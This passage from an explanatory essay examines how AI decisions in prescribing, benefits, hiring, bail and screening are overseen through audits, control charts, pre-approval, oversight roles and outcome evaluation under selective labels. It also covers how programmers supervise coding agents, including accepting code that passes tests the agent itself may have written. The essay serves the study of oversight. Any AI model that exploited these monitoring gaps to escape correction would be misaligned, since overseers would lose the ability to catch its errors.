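In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which had learned of the pilot only after it began, asked the state to suspend it immediately. In its letter, which 11 of the 14 members signed, the board argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgment about the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

The state refused the next day because a physician was still approving every renewal. That answers concerns about the first phase well, but the board's argument applies most strongly to the third, when no physician would see most renewals. KUER's *Utah dismisses medical board call to halt its pioneering AI prescription program* (2026) quotes the board's chair, Alan Smith, as fearing that "nothing's going to happen until we have some deaths."

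Other critics also focused on the later phases. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, objected that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". The American College of Physicians pointed out that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. An audit that checks only whether the renewal was acceptable would not detect a missed chance to do so. According to TechTarget, Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, argued in *Health Affairs* for a system of licensing AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he and other experts don't oppose AI prescribing, but want it to meet standards as rigorous as those for doctors.

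In July the company expected to move to fully automated refills soon, but about seven months into the pilot it was still in the first phase. According to Fierce Healthcare, the company would check only 10% of cases in the next phase, which is a much weaker check than the agreement's review of every decision for 1,000 patients. In November HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported that the state had kept the program but dropped two drugs from its list.

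Utah has since approved similar phases for other companies. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and gels. A physician checks the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly afterwards, and then checks at least 10% each month. A physician chosen by the medical board will oversee the reviews, which makes them more independent than Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes the same move from checking before release to checking afterwards for a separate refill service from August AI. HealthDay reports that the company needs regulators' written approval before it reduces human oversight.

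### When it is acceptable to find out later

Even a well-designed audit finds a harmful decision only after it has taken effect, and most errors fall outside the sample. If auditors discover a fault, the office can search for other people it affected, but someone affected by a one-off mistake that wasn't sampled will probably never hear about it. An office should therefore replace prior approval with audits only where it could accept leaving some errors uncorrected.

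Acne creams are a reasonable candidate for sampled audits. Their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, and a patient who notices these can stop using the cream. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, is a poor candidate because a wrong renewal could be fatal. Utah's memorandum recommended removing flecainide from Doctronic's list.

For some drugs, the state proposed more checks before harm could occur. A patient renewing the blood thinner apixaban would first have to answer questions about bleeding, recent surgery and other medicines, and any worrying answer would send the request to a physician. The first renewal would last only 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days. These rules would limit how long a mistake could continue even if no auditor saw it.

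More frequent audits can also reduce the harm. Suppose a fault affects 100 of 10,000 renewals a month, spread evenly over four weeks. An office that audits 500 renewals at the end of the month will almost certainly find the fault, but by then all 100 patients have received a wrong prescription. If the office instead audits 125 each week, the same total, it has about a 72% chance of finding the fault after the first week, when only 25 patients have received one. The benefit is greatest when a phone call can still prevent harm, for example because the patient has not yet collected the pills.

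Prior approval can also cause harm if patients run out of medicine while they wait. The memorandum cites an estimate that about 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their medicines as prescribed. Faster renewals could prevent only some of those deaths, since people also miss doses because of cost, side effects or forgetfulness. But renewing for a few days and checking afterwards is safer when a missed dose is more dangerous than an unnecessary one and a physician can't review the request before the pills run out.

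## Monitoring the whole system and the institution that runs it

An audit estimates how often an AI system is wrong over one period. Outcome monitoring tracks results month after month, so an office can tell when a system that used to work well no longer does. The heart-sound experiment suggested that individual reviewers are bad at noticing such a decline.

An office monitors a system by choosing something to count, working out the normal count, setting a limit, and deciding beforehand what it will do if the count passes that limit.

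### A control chart for monthly errors

Suppose an AI system decides 10,000 benefit claims a month and gets 100 wrong. Through appeals, phone calls and audits, the office confirms about 25 of these errors in an average month. It plots each month's count on a control chart, a graph with a line marking the limit. Factories have used such charts since the 1920s to spot faults in production.

The count varies by chance even when nothing has changed. If errors occur independently, its standard deviation is about 5, the square root of the average. The usual limit is three standard deviations above the average, so the office would investigate whenever it confirmed more than 40 errors in a month.

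Suppose a factory closes, more claimants have irregular pay, and the system's error rate rises from 1% to 1.4%. The office then confirms an average of 35 errors a month. The count exceeds the limit of 40 in only about one month in six, so the office takes almost six months on average to notice the problem. A lower limit would reveal it sooner but cause more false alarms.

| Alarm rule | Average time between false alarms | Average wait if confirmed errors rise to 35 a month | Average wait if they rise to 50 a month |
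|---|---|---|---|
| More than 40 in one month | 41 years | 5.7 months | 1.1 months |
| More than 35 in one month | 3.7 years | 2.2 months | 1.0 month |
| Running total reaches 15 | More than 16 years | 3 to 4 months | 1.2 months |

The running total is a simple sequential test, which combines evidence from several months. Each month the office adds the number of confirmed errors and subtracts 30, but never lets the total fall below zero. Counts of 34, 35, 35 and 34 would bring it to 4, 9, 14 and 18. The alarm would come in the fourth month, even though no month had more than 35 confirmed errors.

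While the fault lasts, the system makes 40 more errors a month than usual. With a limit of 40, about 230 extra people would get a wrong decision before the alarm, compared with about 90 with a limit of 35. For a single chart, the lower limit is well worth using, because it leads to only one needless investigation every four years or so.

But the office needs more than one chart, because a fault that affects only a small group may barely change the overall count. If it kept 20 similar charts for different regions and types of claim, and set each limit two standard deviations above the average, at least one would give a false alarm in more than a third of months, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms. With limits at three standard deviations, there would be a false alarm in about 4% of months.

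A control chart also detects only change. Robodebt averaged people's income from the start, so a chart that used its first year as the baseline would have treated thousands of false debts as normal. The office should check its baseline against an audit that uses complete records, or against the error rate of the staff who did the work before. It should also be suspicious when the count of confirmed errors falls, because making the appeal form harder to find would lower the count without preventing any errors.

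### What to do when the alarm goes off

An alarm might have a cause outside the AI system. For example, if a charity had just encouraged claimants to appeal, the office would confirm more errors even though the system made no more than usual. Staff should rule out such causes first, then examine a sample of recent decisions.

If most of the new errors involve irregular pay, the office can send those claims to caseworkers and let the system decide the rest. If nobody finds the cause within, say, two weeks, or if the error count passes a second, higher limit, the office should stop the system. The office should set these rules in advance, as it would for an audit.

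A chart is the wrong tool for monitoring very rare, very serious errors. A hospital that expects its system to contribute to one death in ten years can't wait for enough deaths to show a trend. It should pause the system after the first death, at least for similar patients, until someone has worked out whether the same thing could happen again.

### Three levels of oversight

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, distinguish the person who corrects a single output from the people who watch the whole system. They call the first job real-time oversight. Systemic oversight means looking at results over days or weeks and retraining or redesigning the system if necessary. Compliance oversight means making sure the organisation keeps to the law and its contracts. Mandatory review provides only real-time oversight.

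In their hiring example, applicants record answers to interview questions, and an AI system transcribes the answers and rates each person's suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language isn't English, and these errors can lower an applicant's rating.

| Level | Who | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | Sound quality and transcription errors for each applicant | Ignore the rating and assess the applicant independently |
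| Systemic | Technician | Changes in performance and ratings, including differences between groups | Warn the others or stop the ratings |
| Compliance | Compliance officer | Whether reported problems amount to unfairness | Stop the ratings and suggest a solution |

The technician can see problems that the manager can't. Suppose bad transcripts lower the ratings of non-native speakers by 6 points on average, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of 15. A manager who sees 50 applicants, including 10 non-native speakers, could estimate the gap only to within about 10 points. A technician with the ratings of 400 applicants, including 80 non-native speakers, could estimate it to within 4. The gap might still have another cause, so the technician should have someone correct a sample of the transcripts and rerun the ratings.

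The manager can notice one garbled interview and help that applicant the same day. But she also has to fill jobs quickly, which gives her a reason to accept the ratings without checking further.

While working through the example, Gaube and colleagues noticed that two people formally responsible for oversight might each leave a problem to the other. A related weakness in the example is that the technician and the compliance officer can both stop the ratings, but neither is required to do so at any set number. A limit like the one on the control chart would make it clear when someone had failed to do their job. The framework came out of a research seminar, and Gaube and colleagues tried it on four worked examples. They haven't tested whether organisations that use it make fewer harmful mistakes.

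### Making the agency prove its case

Monitoring starts after someone has decided to use a system. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments should scrutinise that decision much more closely. He examined 41 laws, proposals and official documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. None requires an agency to test beforehand whether its staff can oversee the algorithm successfully.

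The 41 documents aren't a representative sample, and ten of them concern risk tools that were already controversial. But Green's main criticism doesn't depend on the exact numbers. He argues that a promise of human oversight makes a bad algorithm look safe, and so helps agencies adopt tools they should have rejected.

In his example from Detroit, police arrested the wrong man after a false facial recognition match, and both the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The investigators should have checked the match more carefully, but the department's leaders chose to rely on such a system.

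Green would make an agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions. The agency would have to show that the use shouldn't be banned, that the algorithm is accurate and fair enough for the task, and that the decision doesn't depend too heavily on individual judgment. If it planned to have people oversee the algorithm, it would also need evidence that they could do so effectively. It might test this oversight with members of the public first, then with its own staff, and it would have to keep tracking overrides after launch.

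The public, or a body answerable to it, would then approve or reject the plan. Green's model is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any new surveillance technology and get the city council's approval before using it. For state and federal agencies, he suggests the American procedure for new regulations, in which an agency publishes a proposal and must respond to comments.

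Under this proposal, an agency that wanted a caseworker to approve every claim would have to show that her approval helped. Where decisions need little discretion and the algorithm has proved trustworthy, Green would let it make all or most of them, and he warns that too much human involvement could make them worse.

An obvious objection is that a small town can't afford two rounds of experiments before it buys software to sort a few hundred parking appeals. Green would apply the full process only to high-stakes uses, and several towns could share one set of tests. Sharing would save money, but the evidence would be weaker because a test with one town's staff may not predict much about how another's would perform.

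The delay caused by Green's process can do more harm than its expense. If caseworkers get 4% of 10,000 monthly claims wrong and the algorithm would get 1% wrong, each month spent on approval results in 300 more wrong decisions, or 3,600 over a year. The process would also require the algorithm to pass a test that the existing system never had to pass. A fairer version would require the agency to publish its caseworkers' error rate next to the algorithm's, so the public could see the harm done by waiting. While it waited for approval, the agency could run the algorithm in the background to collect evidence.

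The process is also open to capture. The company selling the software may be the only party with the skill to test it, and can choose measures that make the software look good. Public meetings attract people with free time and strong interests, and few benefit claimants have the time or technical knowledge to challenge a report. Green accepts that nobody yet knows how to make public participation work well here. Even a fair vote can approve a bad system, and an elected government ran Robodebt. Independent testers and a new decision every few years would help, but would add cost and delay.

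### Licensing a device like a doctor

The FDA is considering a comparable burden of proof for medical devices built on generative AI. In its August 2026 discussion paper, it compares evaluating a device to qualifying as a doctor, according to Mondaq (2026). The device would first undergo benchmark tests of clinical knowledge, safety and communication, which correspond to board exams. Its maker would then have to show that it works in practice, much as a new doctor works under supervision. The maker could test the device on past cases, run it in the background of a clinic or, for the strongest evidence, conduct a randomised trial.

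The FDA is also considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release in return for more monitoring afterwards. The maker could repeat the benchmark tests at intervals, with pass marks set in advance, and clinicians could review samples of real cases. An office would need both, because they detect different problems. A repeated benchmark can reveal that an update has made the device worse, but its test cases may no longer resemble the patients. Clinicians reviewing current cases might notice that the patients have changed.

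The comparison with doctors has limits, because a doctor's abilities change slowly and her mistakes affect only her own patients. When a developer updates the general-purpose model inside a device, every copy can change overnight. If 1,000 patients a day use the device and clinicians review a sample every three months, a fault that begins just after one review could affect about 90,000 patients before the next. The maker should therefore repeat the benchmark both on a fixed schedule and before each update reaches patients.

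The acceptable level of uncertainty before release depends on what the device does. Mondaq reports that the FDA sees less risk in a device that prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection than in one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Monitoring might find a fault in the antibiotic prescriptions before it had done much damage, whereas the first few errors in stroke treatment could be fatal.

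The FDA asked for comments by 19 October. Healthcare providers have asked that technology companies be responsible for safety. This is reasonable for testing before release, but relying on the companies to report their own failures afterwards would be risky. The FDA would have to take further steps before any of these ideas became binding on device makers.

### How programmers supervise their agents

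Programmers are already moving from approval to supervision without waiting for a regulator. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user to approve each action by default, but users can let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracks how this changes as people gain experience. Blockchain News gives the main figures:

| | New users | Experienced users |
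|---|---|---|
| Sessions with all actions approved automatically | about 20% | more than 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | about 5% | about 9% |

The figure of more than 40% applies to people who had used the agent for about 750 sessions. They seem to stop checking every action and instead interrupt when something looks wrong. But the rise in interruptions doesn't prove that they watch more closely, because users who let the agent run can't refuse a bad action at an approval prompt and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic also points out that some users may just be adjusting the settings to suit themselves. People who distrusted the agent may also have stopped using it long before their 750th session, in which case the figure excludes them.

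According to The Decoder, Anthropic describes a "deployment overhang", meaning its models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites an estimate by METR that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. A programmer who expects the agent to fail half the time has good reason to monitor it. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in persuading people to use it more freely.

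Interviews are a useful complement to usage records, which can't show what the programmers were thinking. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They listed things it must never delete, agreed a plan with it and broke large jobs into small ones. They rarely watched it work and did most of their checking at the end.

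That final check often relied on shortcuts. Some developers read the agent's plan and assumed the agent had followed it. Others accepted code that passed its tests, though the agent might have written the tests too and repeated the same misunderstanding in both. One developer had shipped a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that they "looked legit". Another read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked.

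The developers described their own work in the interviews, and nobody compared their accounts with what they had done. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers. Most gave their agents small tasks, which are easier to check at the end, and Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks may need a different kind of oversight. Passi also co-wrote two of the works on agents discussed earlier, so this study isn't fully independent support for them.

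Neither study measured how many of the agent's errors people missed, which an employer would need to know before giving up approvals. A larger sample wouldn't solve this. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people, but a session can end successfully and still leave a bug that appears months later. Anthropic's autonomy research also covers agents built by other companies, but Anthropic says it could see only those agents' separate actions, not how they fitted together. To measure what share of errors people catch, researchers would have to plant errors or trace later defects back to the sessions that caused them.

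### What monitoring needs before it can replace approval

The people who monitor a system need direct access to its decisions and their results. The ombudsman who investigated Robodebt relied on officials for information, and Utah relied on the company's own physicians. An outside examiner should be able to draw her own sample without warning and get the original records for each case. The office should also keep old versions of the system, or she may be unable to find out why it made a decision six months ago.

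Someone must also have the authority to stop the system. Gaube and colleagues point out that overseers need permission, skill and willingness to intervene. Willingness is probably the hardest to secure, because an official who stops a system causes a visible backlog, while the people she has protected may never know. The office could make her job easier by having the system stop by default once errors pass the higher limit, unless a named senior official signs a written reason for keeping it on.

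Finally, the office has to know that it can actually stop the system. It should switch the system off on an ordinary working day and time how long automated decisions keep going out, including letters already at the printer. At 500 decisions a day, a three-day delay would mean that 1,500 people received decisions from a system the office already believed was faulty. The test can double as the outage drill described earlier, since managers will be reluctant to use the switch if staff can't handle the urgent cases. The office should also decide in advance who can turn the system back on, and require that person to first see it succeed on a new sample of the kind of case it got wrong.

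## Why outcome audits can mislead

Audits and control charts work only if the office can find out which decisions were right. For a benefit claim it usually can, because the claimant's payslips show whether she qualified, whatever the office decided. Bail decisions are harder to check, because if a judge keeps a defendant in jail, nobody finds out whether he would have committed a crime if released.

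Outcome audits can mislead when outcomes are visible only for cases decided one way, which statisticians call the problem of selective labels. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives an example from a small-loan company he advised as a student. When a loan officer approved a loan that an AI system would have refused, the company's records showed whether the borrower repaid, but they had no repayment data for loans that the officer refused and the system would have approved.

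### A thousand defendants

Suppose judges release 600 of 1,000 defendants, and 90 of them (15%) reoffend. An algorithm would also release 600 people, but not all the same ones.

| Who would release them | Defendants | Reoffended |
|---|---|---|
| Judges and algorithm | 450 | 45 |
| Judges only | 150 | 45 |
| Algorithm only | 150 | Unknown |
| Neither | 250 | Unknown |

The algorithm's rate would be 7.5% (45 out of 600) if none of the 150 people in the third row would have reoffended, and 32.5% (195 out of 600) if all of them would have. It would be lower than the judges' rate only if fewer than 45 of the 150 would have reoffended.

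The 150 people whom the judges jailed but the algorithm would have released may differ from the 450 whom both would release. The judges may have jailed them because of something the algorithm had no record of, such as a threat made in court. Of the 450, 10% reoffended, so assuming that the 150 would have behaved the same way gives the algorithm a rate of 10%, which could be too low. Lenders face the same problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research which found that tests on approved applicants gave a misleading picture of how accurate and fair lending algorithms were for all applicants.

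### Strict and lenient judges

Some judges release many more people than others, and researchers can use this to fill in some of the missing outcomes. Suppose a court assigns cases almost at random to two judges, who each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge releases 600, of whom 90 reoffend. The lenient judge releases 900. Researchers have the algorithm rank those 900 by risk and remove the riskiest 300. If 72 of the remaining 600 reoffended, the algorithm's rate is 12%, compared with the strict judge's 15%, and both rates are calculated entirely from observed outcomes.

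*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) calls this method contraction. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg and the same co-authors, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail in New York City, and estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to a quarter without jailing more people. Angelova and colleagues also relied on lenient judges to estimate what jailed defendants would have done.

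The method fails if the lenient judge gets easier cases, for example because she works the shifts when police bring in mostly shoplifters. The algorithm would then get credit for her safer defendants. It also benefits from her decisions, because she has already jailed 100 people whom it might have released on its own.

*Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) treats the choice of judge as an "instrument", something that affects the outcome only by changing the decision. This assumption can also be wrong. The better bail judges in the earlier study ordered more supervision and drug treatment, which may have prevented some crimes among the people they released.

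Comparing judges doesn't help with defendants whom no judge releases. Some methods give extra weight to released people who resemble those in jail, but if judges release one in 1,000 people accused of murder, that one person has to stand in for the other 999. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that when experts choose cases by predicting their outcomes, we can't assume every case has a real chance of having its outcome observed. One alternative is to assume that the kinds of cases experts consistently reject would have turned out badly. That is sensible for someone who has threatened a witness, but if all the judges share a prejudice, the cases they reject because of it will also be recorded as bad outcomes.

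The choice matters even more when developers use the data to build the next system. *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (Steging and Zbiegień, 2026) compares five ways of labeling defendants who were denied bail in Pennsylvania and warns of feedback loops. If developers assume that everyone in jail would have absconded, the new system will recommend jail for similar people. If judges follow that advice, nobody will be able to observe whether those people would have absconded.

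### Ranges and lotteries

Without such assumptions, researchers have to accept a range, such as 7.5% to 32.5%. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gets an exact answer by adding two conditions. Among defendants with the same recorded facts, the judge's decision must be unrelated to their risk, which is hard to believe if judges learn anything useful in court. Every kind of defendant must also have some chance of release.

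A weaker assumption can still narrow the range. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy, 2022) allows for private information but limits how much difference it can make. Suppose the 150 people whom only the algorithm would release look the same on paper as the 450 whom both would release. If the judges' private information identified people at most twice as likely to reoffend, at most 30 of the 150 would have done so, and the algorithm's rate is at most 12.5%. The algorithm is sure to beat the judges if the factor is below three. People can still argue about whether judges' private information is good enough to reach that factor, but most of the 62 bail judges used theirs badly.

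The court could also find out by releasing some of the 150 by lottery. If it released 30 and six reoffended, that would suggest a rate of 20% for the whole group, but with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 39%. To have a good chance of telling a rate of 20% from one of 30%, the court would need about 150 such releases. The lottery must also be binding, because if a judge could veto the releases that worried her most, the algorithm would look better than it is.

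Few courts would accept releasing people by lottery, because some of them would commit crimes, although others would be spared months of needless jail. A court could limit the lottery to borderline cases, but it would then learn only about those cases. A lender can run a lottery more easily, by granting a few small loans at random to applicants it would normally refuse.

### Randomising the advice instead

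In the Dane County bail trial described earlier, Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues randomised only whether the judge saw the formula's recommendation. The judge still decided who went free, so this design can be used even where the law requires a person to make the decision.

To see how it gets around the missing outcomes, suppose each group in such a trial has 1,000 defendants:

| | Judge without advice | Judge with advice |
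|---|---|---|
| Released without cash bail | 750 | 730 |
| Released and reoffended | 150 | 140 |
| Released and stayed out of trouble | 600 | 590 |

Nobody knows how many of the people required to pay cash bail would have stayed out of trouble without it. But because people were assigned to the groups at random, each group should contain about the same number of harmless people. If the judge released 10 fewer of them without bail when she had advice, she must have demanded it needlessly from 10 more. In that case, the advice prevented 10 missed crimes and caused 10 needless demands for bail, so the total number of errors didn't change. D’Amour points out that an organisation needs only two figures to make this comparison, the share of people it accepts and the share who are accepted and then fail, and most organisations already collect both.

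The Dane County researchers used this comparison to find that the advice didn't make the judge more accurate.

Judging the formula alone is harder, because it never decided a case. The uncertainty comes from people whom the judge detained but the formula would have released. Either the judge or the formula was wrong about each of them, so each unknown outcome can change the difference between their error counts by two. In the earlier example of 1,000 defendants, 150 such people leave a range 300 errors wide.

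Comparing two similar groups narrows the range. Suppose the formula would release 600 people in each group. In the first, the judge released 450 of those 600, of whom 420 stayed out of trouble and 30 reoffended. In the second, she released 470 of the 600, of whom 400 stayed out of trouble and 70 reoffended. Because the groups are alike, at least 420 of the 600 people in each would stay out of trouble if released, and at least 70 would reoffend. That leaves 110 people in each group whose outcome is unknown, compared with 150 using the first group alone and 130 using the second alone.

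For new crimes of any kind, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the judge did better than the formula if needless cash bail was at least 1.78 times as bad as a missed crime. Below that ratio, the range was too wide to tell which did better. They also looked for cases where the judge should follow the formula, and found them only among defendants with high scores on nearly every risk. A rule based on those cases would have improved the error rate by less than half a percentage point in the worst case.

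The design relies on two further assumptions. First, defendants must not behave differently because the judge saw a recommendation, which they might if she told them about it. Second, what the judge learns from the formula in some cases must not affect her decisions in the others. This is a real risk when the same judge handles both groups, and the researchers used only first-arrest cases to reduce it.

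### When a good warning looks like a false alarm

Even a known outcome may be weak evidence of whether a prediction was right, because someone acted on the prediction. Suppose two AI systems each warn a hospital that 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and doctors treat all of them.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients it warns about | 100 | 100 |
| Would deteriorate without treatment | 60 | 15 |
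| Saved by treatment | 45 | 0 |
| Deteriorate anyway | 15 | 15 |

The hospital can observe only the first and last rows, so both systems appear to have raised 85 false alarms, even though System A was right about 60 patients and helped to save 45 of them. The second row is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened if the decision had been different. The hospital can't score a prediction about what would happen without treatment by looking at patients who were treated.

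If the developer retrains System A on these results, the new version may learn that such patients are in little danger and stop warning about them. Outcomes can also make a wrong prediction look correct. If a system predicts that a comatose patient won't recover, and doctors withdraw life support for that reason, he dies even if he could have recovered.

The Dane County analysis has a version of this problem, which Ben-Michael and colleagues acknowledge. It scores each decision by what the defendant would have done if released without cash bail. If someone would have committed a crime with or without cash bail, demanding cash counts as the correct decision, even though it would not have prevented the crime. Yet much of the public argument over cash bail is about its effects on people. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* gives two examples, whether it deters them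 and whether it punishes the poor.

A hospital can measure what its warnings achieve by showing doctors a random half of them. With System A, about 15% of patients would deteriorate when doctors saw the warning and up to 60% when they didn't. With System B, it would be 15% either way. The best time to do this is when the system is new and nobody knows whether it helps, because few doctors would agree to hide the warnings once they believe in them.

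Without a trial like this, researchers have no known correct answers to check their estimates against. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (2026) tests its method on partly simulated defendants built from the Dane County records, because researchers can know what would have happened under each form of AI assistance only in a simulation.

### Results that arrive too late

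Some outcomes become visible only after the office has had to decide what to do. In the MASAI trial of breast screening, researchers had to wait for interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result. The trial enrolled its last women in December 2022, and Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results in January 2026.

Until then, people had to rely on a proxy, an early measure they hoped would move with the real outcome. The obvious one was the number of cancers found at screening. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper from July 2026, reports a final rise of 29% in cancers found. The fall in interval cancers, described earlier, was much smaller and could have been due to chance.

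So the proxy was right about the direction of the effect but would have led a hospital to expect too much. Some of the extra cancers may also have been harmless. Most were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which the position paper suggests made finding them a real benefit, but a slow-growing cancer that would never have harmed the woman could look the same.

Interval cancers are an imperfect measure of mistakes too. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the screening images of 46 women later diagnosed with interval cancers. They judged that the original readers had clearly missed eight of the cancers (17%), while 19 (41%) had not been visible. The rest showed faint signs. A rise in a clinic's interval cancers may therefore mean that its readers have got worse or that its patients have more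 fast-growing tumours. Deaths, which screening is meant to prevent, take much longer to count.

The model may be out of date by the time the results are known. The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of Transpara, a commercial system. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that version 2.1 was available to clinics from December 2024, 13 months before the trial's final results. The researchers ran both versions on 117,709 old screening examinations from Norway for which the later diagnoses were already known.

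| Share given the highest risk score | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that radiologists found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The new version did better on cancers that people had found, but no better on those they had missed or couldn't have seen. A hospital that checked only the first row, the cancers people had found, would have thought the update a clear improvement. The figures in the second row are nearly equal, but the two versions gave their top score to partly different sets of cancers. Of the 90 interval cancers that the old version gave its top score, the new one gave that score to only 66, and it added 23 others. If a clinic has two radiologists read only the top-scoring scans, as in MASAI, the update would change which women get a second reader.

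Keeping old cases is still the best available remedy when outcomes take years to appear. A hospital can run a new model on ten years of stored scans in a few days, whereas a radiologist can't reread a 2015 scan exactly as she would have read it then. The test assumes that today's patients and scanners resemble those in the archive. It also can't show how radiologists would respond to the model's scores, and a high score can't prevent harm if the radiologist dismisses it.

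### Auditors who make more mistakes than the AI

Many decisions have no later outcome at all, so an office has to rely on an expert's opinion as the reference label. If the expert is less accurate than the AI system, most of the "errors" she finds will be her own. Suppose an auditor is wrong in 12% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases, the AI is wrong in 4%, and their errors are unrelated:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
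|---|---|---|
| Auditor right | 8,448 | 352 |
| Auditor wrong | 1,152 | 48 |

If an AI system wrongly decides 4% of 10,000 yes-or-no cases and a human auditor wrongly decides 12% of them, and their errors are independent, we can expect them to disagree in 1,504 cases, or 15%. The AI is wrong in only 352 of those, or 23%. An office that treated the auditor's decisions as correct would put the AI's error rate at 15%, nearly four times the true figure. Even if the AI made no errors, the office would still measure an error rate of 12%, because it would count the auditor's mistakes as the AI's.

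If the office knows that the auditor is wrong in a share *a* of cases, it can correct for this. With unrelated errors, the rate of disagreement is *d* = *a* + *e* − 2*ae*, so

*e* = (*d* − *a*)/(1 − 2*a*)

With *d* at 15.04% and *a* at 12%, this gives the right answer of 4%, but the result is very sensitive to *a*. If the office believed the auditor was wrong in 10% of cases, it would get 6.3%, and if it believed 14%, it would get 1.4%.

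Having a second auditor settle the disagreements blind, as described earlier, works much better. If she is also wrong in 12% of cases, she will confirm about 310 of the 352 real errors and wrongly blame the AI in about 138 of the other 1,152 cases. The measured error rate is then 4.5%, close to the true rate of 4%, even though both auditors err three times as often as the AI.

This depends on everyone's errors being unrelated, which they rarely are. When the auditor makes the same error as the AI, the wrong answer is marked correct and the AI looks better than it is. Suppose an auditor sees the AI's answers first and objects to only 150 of the 10,000, and 50 of those 150 are real errors. The measured error rate is then 1.5%, when the true rate is 4%. A high rate of agreement, like the one between the AI and the physicians in Utah, can therefore understate or overstate the AI's accuracy.

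If an AI seems less accurate for women, the system may be worse for them, or doctors may diagnose them less accurately and so provide worse labels. More data of the same kind won't show which is true. *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning* explains that biased labels can't be detected from such data alone. To find out, an office can compare the labels with some other outcome, or have experts examine a smaller set of cases much more closely.

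Measurements and statistics can mislead in the same way. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* mentions using healthcare spending as a proxy for how much care people need. This proxy makes patients who can't get care look healthy. The paper recommends that dataset publishers record who chose the labels and how they produced them, so that an auditor at least knows what she is comparing the AI with.

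### Measuring people and AI together

Claims that AI outperforms people have the same weaknesses. Random errors in the reference labels make the better side's lead look smaller. Suppose an AI is wrong in 4% of cases, doctors in 9%, and the labels in 5%. The measured error rates would be 8.6% for the AI and 13.1% for the doctors, so the doctors would appear to make about one and a half times as many errors as the AI, when they make more than twice as many. If the doctors who wrote the labels share habits with the doctors in the test, the AI looks worse still. If the AI learned from labels by the same group, it looks better than it should.

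Dyevre separates three questions about AI in courts that people often confuse, and each needs different evidence. The first is whether a tool predicts well, which researchers usually check on released defendants. The second is whether it predicts better than a judge, which depends mostly on the people whom only one of them would release. The third is whether its advice improves a judge's decisions, which a trial like Dane County's can test directly. Evidence that a tool predicts well doesn't answer the other two questions.

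Missing outcomes also distort what institutions learn from experience. When a released defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but nobody can identify which people in jail would have been harmless if released. A court that adjusts its judges' practices or its algorithm only after visible failures will therefore tend to become stricter.

An office that automates its decisions can keep measuring how well both people and the AI decide by sending a small random share of cases to people who don't see the AI's answer. Suppose a lender gives 500 of its 10,000 yearly applications to loan officers. They will approve some that the AI would have refused, and repayments on those loans will show whether the AI was too strict. Because the 500 are chosen at random, the lender can also compare the two groups' overall results. But the loans that only the officers would approve aren't a random sample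 of what the AI refuses, so granting a few loans by lottery would still be useful.

If people are wrong in 9% of cases and the AI in 4%, giving people 500 cases a year for the comparison would cause about 25 extra errors. A gap that large would be obvious within the year, but a gap of one percentage point could again take most of a decade to detect. The staff must also stay in practice, or the test will compare the AI with people who have lost their skills.

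Under mandatory review, when a reviewer replaces the AI's answer, the office may never learn what would have happened if she had left it alone, so it can't tell from its records whether her overrides help. If the law allows it, the office could let a random 500 outputs take effect without review and compare their results with those of reviewed outputs. If the law requires a person to approve every case, the office can still choose at random which cases the reviewer decides with the AI's answer and which she decides without it. That would measure whether the AI's advice helps her, but not whether the AI would do better without her.
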